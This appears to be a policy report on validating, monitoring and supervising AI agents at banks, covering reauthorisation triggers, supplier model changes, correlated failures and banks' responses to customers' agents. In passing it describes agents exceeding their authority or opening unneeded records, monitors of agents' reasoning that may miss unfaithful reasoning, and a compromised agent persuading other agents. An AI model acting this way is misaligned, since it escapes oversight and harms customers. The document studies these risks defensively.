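An agent that takes many steps to finish a task has many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, all 20 steps of a 20-step task succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
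| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 36.4% |

Because errors compound across steps, a small change in an agent's reliability can have a large effect on a whole task. If a model update lowers success per step from 99% to 98%, the success rate of a 20-step task falls from 82% to 67%. A validator testing steps one at a time would need about 800 tests to have a good chance of noticing the change, while about 50 complete runs would give the same chance. The two methods take a similar amount of computing, since 50 runs contain 1,000 steps, but complete runs also test the hand-offs between steps.

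Real steps are rarely independent. If the same few difficult cases cause most of the errors, those errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs succeed than the formula predicts. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake. But a later step can work as intended and still build on an earlier error. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, warns that the result can be technically coherent but wrong for its context. For example, an agent that misreads a customer's income might apply every lending rule correctly to the wrong figure.

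In Han's longest chains, only the agents at the start saw the credit application. Later agents worked from earlier agents' reports, so they could not recover a detail that all the agents before them had left out. The earlier scorecard had denied 12 of the 32 applicants, referred 10 and approved 10. With 50 agents, one small model denied 30 of the 32, while a slightly larger one referred 30. Longer chains also involved more text and more agents at each stage, so length may not be the only cause of these differences.

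### Renewing approval when something changes

The main proposals would have the bank test the complete workflow before use, monitor it while it runs, and decide again whether the agent may keep operating (reauthorise it) when a listed event occurs. These steps would replace a single test and a review date.

The sixth of eight practices in JPMorgan Chase's letter, "Evaluation, Validation, and Continuous Assurance", covers testing and monitoring. The bank says firms should look beyond the model to the tools an agent calls, the information it retrieves, its memory, the logic that orders its steps and its interactions with other systems. For riskier agents, testers should try to induce the agent to exceed its purpose or authority. Once the agent is in use, staff should examine important intermediate steps as well as results. One warning sign is an agent that queries databases it does not need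 or opens more customer records than the task requires. The bank says all of this should be proportionate to risk. It describes many practices for governing agents as "nascent" and not yet uniform across the industry, and it gives no test results.

Hsu and colleagues focus on when an approval should lapse. They propose an Agent Reliability Profile, a document that records how freely an agent may act, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. Certain failures block a profile no matter how well the agent performs on average. For example, an agent that triages financial crime alerts must not invent facts in a draft report.

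Each profile has an expiry date and lists the changes that would void the profile earlier. In the paper's two worked examples, a profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The paper is a working draft of a framework and has no test data. It does not specify which changes need a full evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

Narayanan and Nagaraj turn the bank's inventory of models into a live control. An agent may run only while the inventory marks it as validated, and software updates its status without waiting for a person. The agent's tier determines how often the software checks for changes. They calculate a score out of 38 as:

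score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access

Impact scores run from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and tool access from 0 to 20, with more points for tools whose effects can't be undone. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the bottom tier. If the refund agent had an impact of 7, full autonomy, one tool with irreversible effects (5 points) and three that only read internal data (half a point each), it would score 23.6 and fall in the middle.

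For the top tier, the software compares the prompt with the approved version every time the agent runs, and checks hourly for a new foundation model. It makes both checks daily for the middle tier and weekly for the bottom one. With daily checks, the refund agent could run on a faulty new model for up to a day and lose about $69,000 before the software detected the new model.

Their system also checks for drift in an agent's written reasoning. It converts the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, averages the recent ones, and measures how far that average has moved from the average during validation. In a simulation of 17 agents, the monitor flagged all seven with added drift and none of the other ten. However, the data were synthetic and the added drift was large, so real agents would be a harder test. A simpler way of setting the threshold would have flagged healthy top-tier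 agents about 90% of the time. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The table combines events from these proposals.

| Event | Proposed response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version of the foundation model | Suspend the agent, discard the old monitoring baseline and retest | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
| The prompt in use differs from the approved prompt | Send an alert and suspend the agent until staff review the change | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
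| The agent gets a new setting or a more consequential type of action, or loses a critical control | Void the profile and retest in full or in part | Hsu and colleagues |
| The bank rearranges a chain of agents, or a supplier withdraws settings the bank needs to replay decisions | Reauthorise the agent | Han |
| The agent uses data beyond what its task needs | Treat it as possible misuse or expansion of scope | JPMorgan Chase |
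| Reasoning drifts past the threshold, by up to half as much again | Have a person review a sample while the agent keeps running | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
| Reasoning drifts further, or a smaller drift stays unresolved for 2 to 14 days, depending on tier | Quarantine the agent and retest in full | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
| An agent fails its test | Block every agent that depends on it, directly or through others | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
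| The approval period ends | Renew the profile with fresh evidence | Hsu and colleagues |

An event list works only for events that the bank can see. Staff can compare prompts themselves, but they depend on the supplier to report changes on its side. Gradual changes in customers' requests have no specific date, so monitoring has to catch them. The fixed expiry date is a backstop for whatever monitoring misses.

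If a bank runs 50 agents on one foundation model, a single new release of that model also triggers 50 retests at once. Hsu and colleagues note that BNY, a large American bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such platforms, they propose one profile that sets limits for every agent built there and that each agent's own profile can refer to. This saves work, but if the platform's profile becomes void, so does every profile that refers to it.

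Suspending an agent also makes its customers wait for a person. Narayanan and Nagaraj allow no exceptions for the top two tiers when the model changes. A bank could avoid most of the interruption by testing the new version while the old one still runs, if the supplier keeps the old version available.

Even after reauthorising an agent, a bank may have to explain decisions made by an earlier version. If a customer challenges a loan denial six months later, the current version may give a different answer and explanation. Han therefore recommends keeping the model itself where possible, along with the data it received, its settings, the replies from its tools and the messages between agents. The bank may be unable to keep a model that runs on a supplier's servers. In that case, Han's remaining options are to run a model locally or give the agent less authority.

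### Is traditional validation ineffective for agents?

Some in the industry doubt that validation is the right tool at all. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), two groups that represent large American and international banks, told the Financial Stability Board that traditional validation processes are "ineffective for probabilistic AI models", which can give different outputs for the same input. They wrote that banks instead measure performance against the aims of the use case, risk thresholds and business results. Banks often use AI tools to check all of an agent's activity in near real time, where a person would check a sample. The Bank Policy Institute had argued in October 2025 that the 2011 guidance was the wrong framework for probabilistic AI models.

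In a letter to the same board on the same day, JPMorgan Chase said it had found adapting its existing frameworks most effective. Sharma also wanted to revise the 2011 guidance rather than abandon it. Two months later, the agencies replaced it with a text that leaves out AI agents.

The two camps disagree less than the word "ineffective" suggests. The industry groups also ask for freedom to adapt existing frameworks, and they list "evaluation, validation, and continuous assurance" among their controls. They seem to object to one kind of validation, in which a reviewer inspects inputs, processing and outputs and expects the same result each time.

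The claim is wrong if taken literally, because banks have long validated probabilistic models, such as value-at-risk models. Validators can also test an agent statistically by running it many times and estimating how often it breaks a rule.

The mathematics is simple if the tests are independent. An agent with a failure rate of f passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

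f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) uses this formula to show how little a short test proves. After 12 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean tests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Several versions of one case do not count as independent tests, because an agent that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand the others.

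Detecting a slight change also takes many test runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Researchers needed about nine runs of the whole benchmark, or 4,500 attempts, to detect a two-point improvement, and about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts, to detect a one-point improvement.

Huyut's experiment shows that such testing can produce definite findings. Adding the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. The reviewer changed the result in only 28 pairs of conversations, but it improved 24 of them, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The tests also showed that the models miscounted dates, a fault that had little to do with randomness. On loan cancellations, they were right in only 67% to 71% of cases, whichever harness they used. A bank could find that fault before launch and use ordinary software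 to calculate the dates.

The industry groups have a stronger point about the limits of statistical testing. A test estimates the failure rate only for the version that the validators ran and the kinds of case they chose. It cannot cover every combination of inputs, tools and steps, which is why *VITAL* recommends choosing cases by risk, including foreseeable misuse and rare failures with serious consequences. It also cannot rule out a failure that happens once in a million actions. Using AI to monitor all activity helps with both problems, but somebody has to establish how often the monitor is wrong, which means validating another probabilistic system.

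### Can AI speed up validation?

Reauthorising agents every few weeks would require much faster validation than most banks are used to. Banks might give some of the work to AI agents, which can read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings. But a bank that digitises its records, automates its tests and adds an agent at the same time can easily credit the agent with all the time saved.

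Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a way to separate these effects. The bank compares its current practice with an automated workflow that contains no AI. It then adds one agent task to that workflow and compares again. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the automated tests had not already reported it. The method also counts false alarms, unnecessary requests and any false statement by the developer that the agent repeats as true. If an ordinary program could make a finding, the bank adds an automated test for it before the next round, so the agent then has to improve on a stronger workflow.

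The demonstration used six versions of an invented credit scorecard, with five faults in all. The automated tests reported three of them. No AI agent took part. Instead, Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five sets of scripted responses, including those of an ideal validator and a "parrot" that repeated whatever the automated tests had found. The parrot scored three out of five on a simple count of faults found, but it found neither of the two that the tests had missed.

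One of those two problems was a group of borrowers with 45 defaults where the model expected 20. After Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automatic test for that problem, the parrot's count rose to four out of five, though its behaviour had not changed. The exercise shows that the scoring method can distinguish useful help from repetition. It is still unknown whether a real agent would help, and the paper sets out a pilot with 24 agent outputs to begin finding out.

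The paper also calculates how many hours of staff time an agent must save per validation to cover its cost. With a fixed cost of $100,000, a further $100 per validation and staff time at $150 an hour, the agent must save about 67 hours per validation if the bank does 10 validations, or 14 hours if it does 50. Any hours people spend checking and correcting the agent's work reduce the saving. Frequent revalidation would strengthen the case for using an agent by spreading the fixed cost over more validations, but a quick retest after a minor change may involve less than 14 hours of work.

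Ordinary automation may provide much of the speed that revalidation needs. Huyut's program scored all 3,120 conversations from the action logs without an AI judge, and a bank with a similar set of cases could rerun its tests after every update. People still have to write cases that are hard enough to show differences between harnesses. Huyut's first pilot used a shorter manual and simpler requests, and every harness scored between 97.3% and 100%, which was too close to distinguish them.

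## What can a bank check in a supplier's agent?

Suppose the bank buys its refund agent instead of building it. A software firm writes the agent's prompts, connects its tools and runs it for the bank. The firm uses a separate developer's foundation model through a cloud company, which runs the model on its own servers. The bank has a contract only with the software firm. The cloud company and the developer are nth parties, the industry's term for a supplier's suppliers, their suppliers, and so on.

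Any of the three companies can change how the agent behaves, but the bank can do much less about the two it has no contract with.

| What the bank can do | Software firm | Cloud company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Documents, audit reports, the agent's results, and its logs if the contract allows | Public documentation and whatever the software firm passes on | Release notes, retirement dates and published test results |
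| Test | The complete agent, on the bank's own cases | The hosted model, but only through the agent | The same model through the bank's own account, without the firm's prompts and tools |
| Contract for | Anything the firm will accept | Only what the software firm can obtain | Only what the software firm or cloud company can obtain |
| Stop | The agent's access to the bank's systems | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

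The bank has the most control where the agent connects to the bank's systems. A refund takes effect only when the bank's payment system accepts the agent's instruction, so the bank can record every instruction and revoke the agent's access without anyone's permission. The bank's record shows what the agent did, but what the agent had read and which rule it applied are in the software firm's logs instead. Revoking access also does not stop the agent from acting in the supplier's systems, for example by emailing the bank's customers.

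A bank may unknowingly depend on an AI provider it has never dealt with, because many software vendors now build their products on other companies' AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers add that suppliers put AI into minor tools that they may not consider "material" enough to disclose. A supplier can also add an agent to a product the bank bought years ago without changing the contract, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out.

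### How routine checks miss an overnight change

One Tuesday night, the software firm switches the refund agent to a newer model, perhaps because it is cheaper. The product's name, price and connection to the bank stay the same, but by Wednesday morning 2% of refunds are wrong.

The bank's questionnaire does not help. Before signing, the firm named the model it used and said it tested updates before releasing them. The firm has since changed models, so the first answer is out of date. The second may still be true, because the firm may have tested the new model without including the kind of refund that the model gets wrong.

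An audit report is unlikely to help either. American technology suppliers commonly offer a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls over areas like security and availability. The more thorough type covers how the controls worked over a past period, often 6 to 12 months. An auditor might later confirm that the right manager approved Tuesday's change and that the firm recorded it properly, but that wouldn't show whether customers were owed their refunds.

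If the bank reassesses the supplier once a year and the change falls on a random date, the next reassessment is six months away on average. At $69,120 a day, the bank would lose about $12.6 million by then if nothing else exposed the fault. Monthly performance reports come sooner, but they often measure uptime and response times, which the fault doesn't affect. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists agents that keep running while taking unauthorised actions among the risks that conventional technology controls may miss.

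A bank could do better by testing the agent every night on a fixed set of cases with known answers. About 150 cases would probably expose the fault if it affected them at the same 2% rate. Staff could also compare each answer with the previous night's, which would make changes easier to spot than in a fresh random sample. But the bank would need a test copy with the same model, prompt and settings as the live agent, and only the software firm can provide one.

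### What notice do model developers give?

A customer of a model developer can often "pin" a version by requesting a dated release by name instead of whichever release the developer currently offers under a general name. Pinning only delays a change of model, because developers eventually retire old versions.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic announced on 13 August 2025 that it would retire its Claude Sonnet 3.5 models on 22 October, 70 days later.

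These periods apply only to retirement, not to smaller changes such as a new safety filter.

Both developers send notices to customers using the model, which in this chain means the software firm or the cloud company. The bank finds out only if one of them tells it. Suppose the software firm gets 60 days' notice, spends three weeks choosing and testing a replacement, and takes another week to write to its customers. The bank then has 32 days to test the new agent. If its validators need six weeks, the bank must either suspend the agent or run it without a full test.

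A company in the middle of the chain may withdraw a model before its developer does, so the bank can't rely on the developer's website alone. Anthropic planned to retire Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, as the automation company Make told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. But the data company Snowflake planned to withdraw the model from its own platform on 1 May, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. A Snowflake customer relying on Anthropic's date would have been 45 days late. Anthropic advises users of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email.

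Even a direct customer can find a shutdown notice unclear. OpenAI announced that it would shut down several dated versions of GPT-5 on 10 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running one of those versions in a live product asked whether the notice covered only that version or the whole model family. A bank two steps further down the supply chain would need the same answer to know whether its agent was about to change.

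It also matters whether a retired model stops working or is replaced automatically. Make warned that its customers' automated workflows would fail after the retirement because every request to the old model would return an error. Staff notice that kind of disruption at once, but an automatic replacement is harder to notice. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a summary from a service that tracks such changes, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for some customers' GPT-4o systems from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired the model. An agent on one of those systems could move without interruption to a model that nobody at the bank had tested.

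### Should a bank answer for what it cannot see?

In their July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers asked supervisors to take account of banks' limited ability to investigate and control AI suppliers. They argued that a bank may have no feasible way to assess every link in a supply chain that keeps changing, especially when developers keep a model's design and training data secret. They proposed that banks focus on managing agents' outputs, including intermediate results, and on judging how well each supplier manages its own suppliers.

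The groups also argued that a single bank can't easily negotiate strong safeguards because many banks depend on the same few large AI companies. The problem is plausible for banks of any size, although the groups represent large banks and have an interest in lighter expectations. JPMorgan Chase wrote that its controls on suppliers' agents may depend on what technology providers can and will disclose, and it asked for policies setting minimum controls for those providers. In November 2025, the OCC sought comments on community banks' difficulties in negotiating with the companies that run their main account systems, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC eases community bank BSA rules, seeks input on core providers* (2025).

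However, a bank that uses a supplier has the same duty to operate safely and obey the law as if it did the work itself. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC state this long-standing rule in their 2023 guidance. A customer charged a fee in error has dealt only with the bank and did not choose its software supplier. If outsourcing reduced the duty, a bank could escape responsibility for a risky activity by moving it to a supplier it knew little about.

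On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework creates no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig, it indicates that a bank that outsources AI generally remains accountable for the AI's risks, and it extends examiners' scrutiny to AI from a supplier's supplier.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the industry groups accept that banks remain accountable. They object to treating accountability as a demand for "full visibility or control" over every component. That objection is reasonable for a model developer's training data, which no bank is likely to inspect, but much less persuasive for the software firm. The bank chose that firm and can test its agent. It can also refuse to give the agent access to payments until the firm explains how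 it handles updates, and can limit the agent to fewer tasks if it can't get an explanation.

#### Replacing a supplier

The Financial Stability Board suggested that exit plans might include switching to another AI provider or returning to manual work. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers replied that neither may be practical. A substitute model can perform differently and bring different biases and risks, and there are few large providers. Where a bank can't replace a supplier, the two groups want supervisors to accept other protections, such as continuity plans, reduced service, fallback controls and contract terms.

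No bank is likely to keep 450 clerks on standby to do the refund agent's work by hand. A realistic fallback would be a small team that handles urgent or large refunds while the other customers wait.

The argument about substitute models is weaker, because banks will have to change models anyway. When a developer gives between 60 days and six months' notice of a model's retirement, its customers have to prepare a substitute. A new version from the same developer can also decide cases differently, as Han found with successive releases of Claude Opus. A bank that can test and adopt a replacement before each retirement already has much of what it needs to change developers. Keeping the test cases, written refund policy and past logs itself would help the bank, since a departing supplier has little reason to provide them quickly.

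### What could banks and suppliers agree?

Some remedies need only the software firm's signature, while others depend on companies that have no contract with the bank.

| Remedy | What the bank would gain | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to retest before a change takes effect | The software firm, with matching notice from the cloud company and developer |
| Tested boundaries in the contract | A clear basis for deciding whether the agent exceeded its authority | The software firm |
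| Access to logs | Evidence of what the agent read and how it acted | The software firm, and the cloud company for records that only it holds |
| Right to suspend | A way to stop the service without breaking the contract | The software firm |
| AI bill of materials | A standard list of the agent's components | Developers, cloud companies and software firms, with regulators or an industry body to set the format |
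| Shared responsibility model | A clear division of tasks along the chain | Banks, software firms, cloud companies and developers, with supervisors willing to rely on it |

#### Notice of changes

A promise to report "material changes" lets the software firm decide what is material. The contract would work better if it listed the changes to report, including a new model version, an edited prompt, a new tool and a move to another cloud company. It could also require the firm to keep the old version running until the bank has tested the new one, as long as the developer still offers the old one.

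Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a known weakness should not stay open for 30 days. The supplier could make the fix and tell the bank immediately, and the bank could lower the agent's refund limit until it has retested the agent.

The software firm can pass on only the notice it receives, so some banks would like the law to bind developers directly. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers point to a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers of certain automated decision systems to give the businesses that use them technical documentation and notice of material updates. The law covers systems that materially influence "consequential" decisions about people, so it may not cover an agent that refunds fees.

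#### Boundaries that both sides can test

Many software contracts describe what a product can do. A contract for an agent also needs to define the agent's delegated authority, meaning the actions it may take, on whose behalf and within what limits. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) recommends listing the data, systems, tools and accounts the agent may use, and stating exactly when it must stop and ask a person. In the law firm's example, a customer service agent may answer questions about accounts and book appointments, but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for a claim.

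The bank and the supplier can check the refund agent against its logs if the contract sets specific rules. For example, the agent might have to refund no more than $500 per claim, pay only to the account that was charged, and pass any claim older than 90 days to a person. A requirement to "handle refunds responsibly" would be almost impossible to test. The agent could follow all three rules and still wrongly grant or refuse a refund, so the contract also needs an acceptable error rate and an agreed set of cases for measuring it.

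Suppliers may resist paying damages for every small breach. For higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown suggests a compromise in which the supplier owes a remedy only for material breaches but reports every action outside the agent's authority. This works well for the bank because a minor breach can be the first sign of a serious fault. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may similarly treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable.

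The contract should also specify who pays for the agent's errors. Steptoe advises banks to consider whether their contracts allocate responsibility for AI-related losses. Compensation from the supplier can cover the bank's losses, but the bank still has to find the affected customers and correct their accounts.

#### Logs and suspension

To investigate a wrong refund, the bank needs to know which model version ran, which documents and customer records the agent retrieved, which tools it called, and what authorised the payment. JPMorgan Chase lists similar items in its account of traceability. The software firm may hesitate to share its prompts, which competitors could copy, or logs that include other customers' data. The firm could agree to give the bank all records of actions on the bank's accounts and let a small group of reviewers inspect the prompts.

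Access has to be quick as well as complete. A right to audit the supplier after 30 days' written notice helps a bank investigate last year's errors, but its operations team needs a live feed to explain this morning's refunds.

The bank can cut off the agent's access even if the contract doesn't mention suspension, but it might then owe fees or be in breach. A contractual right to suspend the agent removes that risk. The contract should also require the supplier to stop work in progress on its own systems, preserve the logs and tell the bank which refunds were incomplete when the agent stopped.

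#### A bill of materials

A bill of materials is a list of parts, like the one a manufacturer keeps for a car. For an agent, it could list the model and its version, the cloud company, the main data sources and any outside services the agent calls. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers want AI suppliers to disclose such information in a standard format, and also suggest "data cards" or labels like those on food.

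If suppliers listed their components in a common format, a bank could search all the lists at once. When a developer announced that it was retiring a component, the bank could find every affected product in minutes instead of sending out hundreds of questionnaires. But suppliers would have to update their lists whenever a component changed. In the example above, an annual list would have been wrong by Wednesday morning.

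The industry groups are not quite consistent. They warn supervisors against making banks keep "exhaustive inventories", yet they want suppliers to produce the information that such inventories would contain. Their position makes sense if the company that knows about a component should record it. But the proposal creates little work for banks and more for suppliers, so suppliers may not volunteer to do it.

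#### Dividing the work

Cloud companies already use shared responsibility models. Typically, the cloud company secures its buildings and machines, while the customer decides who may open the files stored on them. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers support a similar model for AI, in which each task would go to the party best placed to manage the risk. The Financial Stability Board mentions this model in its consultation report.

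For the refund agent, the developer might test the model for general weaknesses and announce new versions. The cloud company would keep the pinned version available and report outages. The software firm would test the prompts and tools together, and the bank would set the refund policy, limit the agent's access and check the results. Listing these duties helps most with tasks that everyone assumes somebody else is doing, such as checking whether a new safety filter makes the agent refuse valid claims.

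Unless the law changes, the bank is still legally responsible to its customers and supervisors when the developer fails to do its assigned tasks. Dividing the tasks would help the bank show what it relied on and pursue the company that failed, but the developer is bound only if it has agreed to the terms with someone in the supply chain.

### Why can many agents fail together?

Better contracts can reduce the risk from one supplier, but they do little about the risk of many banks depending on the same model. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given month, one agent a month becomes faulty on average. If the faults are independent, the chance of ten or more agents becoming faulty in the same month is about 1 in 13 million. If all the faults come from one shared model, the average is still one a month, but there is a 1 in 100 chance each month that all 100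 agents develop the fault at once.

Real agents fall somewhere between those extremes. Suppose each of K agents has losses with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average loss per agent is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

If the correlation between agents is 0.2, spreading the same work over 100 agents cuts the variance to about 21% of its value for one agent, and using 1,000 agents cuts it only to about 20%. Adding agents averages out the variation that is independent between them, but not the variation they share.

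Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, prove a related result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. When agents share a foundation model, expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) cannot fall below a certain floor, however many agents there are. A bad update could make the agents fail together, and so could an attack, since a trick that works on one agent may work on the rest. The model also becomes a more attractive target as more agents depend on it.

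Using several models doesn't remove every common failure, because agents may read each other's messages and act on them. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad, they can all move in the same direction even if they share no model. A compromised agent might also persuade others in ordinary language, so separating their computer systems would not be enough.

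They conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the shared risk of irreversible harm, either by taking a dangerous power away from the agents or by reducing their common dependence. Much of this follows from their assumptions, including that review can't intercept an irreversible action. The conclusion is still useful for deciding where controls should go, because a bank can recover some mistaken refunds after detecting them but can't make a published customer record secret again.

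The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and nobody has measured how strongly real banks' agents would fail together. Huyut's tests suggest that two banks using the same model would share some faults, such as miscounting dates, but not faults that depend on the software around it.

A bank can reduce its exposure to any one developer by running some agents on a second developer's model, but it then has two models to test and two sets of retirement dates to follow. If every bank divides its agents between the same two developers, the financial system still depends heavily on both. The OCC's framework suggests that a bank's internal reports may include concentrations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Such reports would show how much one bank relies on a developer, but only an authority that collects them from many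 banks can see how much the whole system relies on that developer.

### Can supervisors oversee AI suppliers directly?

The European Union and the United Kingdom have laws that let financial authorities oversee important suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, also requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts, plan how they would leave important suppliers, and obtain rights of access, inspection and audit when a service supports a critical or important function. A software firm that wants such business in the EU has to accept those terms, which partly makes up for a bank's weak bargaining power.

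DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical, based on how many financial firms depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. One of the three authorities then leads oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations do not bind the supplier, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks suspend use of its service.

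The first list, which the authorities published in November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all host foundation models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. European overseers could therefore inspect a designated cloud company in the refund agent's chain, but not an independent developer unless a later list added it.

DORA deals mainly with outages, cyberattacks and recovery, so its rules fit the cloud company better than the model. A supplier of a critical or important function must tell the bank about developments that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. The supplier may not have to report a new model that answers every request on time but misjudges 2% of refunds, unless the agreed service levels cover accuracy.

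The UK's critical third parties regime took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the services the supplier provides to financial firms. Their rules cover incident reporting, testing, the supplier's own supply chain and change management. The change management requirement is especially relevant to model updates. But the rules bind only designated suppliers, and as of January 2026 the Treasury had designated none. Parliament's Treasury Committee was urging it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

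The United States has no equivalent system of designation. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal banking agencies can examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers want regulators to use the law to obtain more controls and transparency from companies further up the chain. The law applies more easily to the software firm, which works for the bank under contract, than to a developer that may not know which banks use its model. Direct oversight of suppliers in any of these places does not replace the bank's own duties, so a bank must still test the agent it bought even if its cloud company is supervised.

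## What do banks do about their customers' agents?

A bank can decline to buy a supplier's agent that it distrusts, but it doesn't choose which agents its customers sign up for and send to its website. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and Americans downloaded it 2.5 million times between 8 and 19 September, according to Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026). Its rivals include Instinct, from the start-up Spear Street Technology, and OpenAI's Dots. People use such agents to cancel subscriptions or pay by credit card (The Paypers, 2026).

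Third-party risk management gives banks little control over customers' agents because every stage assumes that the bank chose the supplier. The customer chose Muse, only the customer has a contract with Meta, and Meta doesn't have to tell the bank when it changes the model. The bank can still refuse the agent access, but only if it can recognise the agent.

An agent is difficult to detect when the customer has given it a username and password. National Law Review (2026) notes that such an agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. The bank's log attributes everything to the customer. Even so, a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block these transactions, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Both accounts can be right, since a bank can look for other clues,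 such as an unfamiliar network address or clicks too fast for a person. But a bank can count only the agents it catches, so its figures don't show how many it misses.

### Blocks, read-only access and new terms

In October and November 2026, large American banks used different combinations of three measures: blocking agents from acting inside accounts, letting them read data through approved connections, and changing the banks' terms so that customers bear the losses. The table draws mainly on National Law Review and on IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

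| Firm | Agents acting in accounts | Read-only access | Terms on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them (announced 13 October) | Yes, through open banking companies such as Plaid | From 1 January 2027, the customer authorises everything the agent does |
| Bank of America | Limits them while it works out who is liable (14 October) | Yes, through authorised connections | Warned customers on 27 October against sharing logins |
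| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or transact (16 October) | Limited, through certain open banking companies | Since mid-November, the customer is responsible for the agent's activity |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents (16 October) | Yes; also developing a direct connection for agents | No change reported |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them (reported 22 October) | Not reported | No change reported |
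| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but may restrict any agent at any time | Yes, through open banking companies | From 24 November, use is at the customer's own risk |

Open banking companies such as Plaid pass account data from banks to other apps with the customer's consent. An agent connected through Plaid can see a JPMorgan customer's balance but cannot send money or pay a bill. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan has set no timeline for allowing more.

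The Swedish news site Realtid's *Bankerna* describes only a warning about logins in Bank of America's terms, while TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* counts the bank among those that changed their terms. Citigroup's terms are the strictest on losses, which the customer must bear even if the AI tool leaks the login or someone hacks it, according to Realtid.

Wells Fargo is the exception on access. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank's own summary, tells customers that the bank may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. Under the full terms, the bank has no duty to monitor what agents do, and the customer is responsible even when an agent exceeds its instructions. The customer must also withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal and show it on request. A spokesperson explained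 that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it.

These terms make the customer responsible for detecting a fault as well as for its cost. If an agent starts making wrong payments at 2 a.m. and Wells Fargo is not watching for them, the payments may continue until the customer wakes up and checks.

Other banks have followed. Citizens has emailed its customers a similar message, and PNC's new terms, which take effect on 19 December, bar outside agents from transacting (WPXI, *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts*, 2026). Some smaller banks are instead giving agents access (Yang, *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*).

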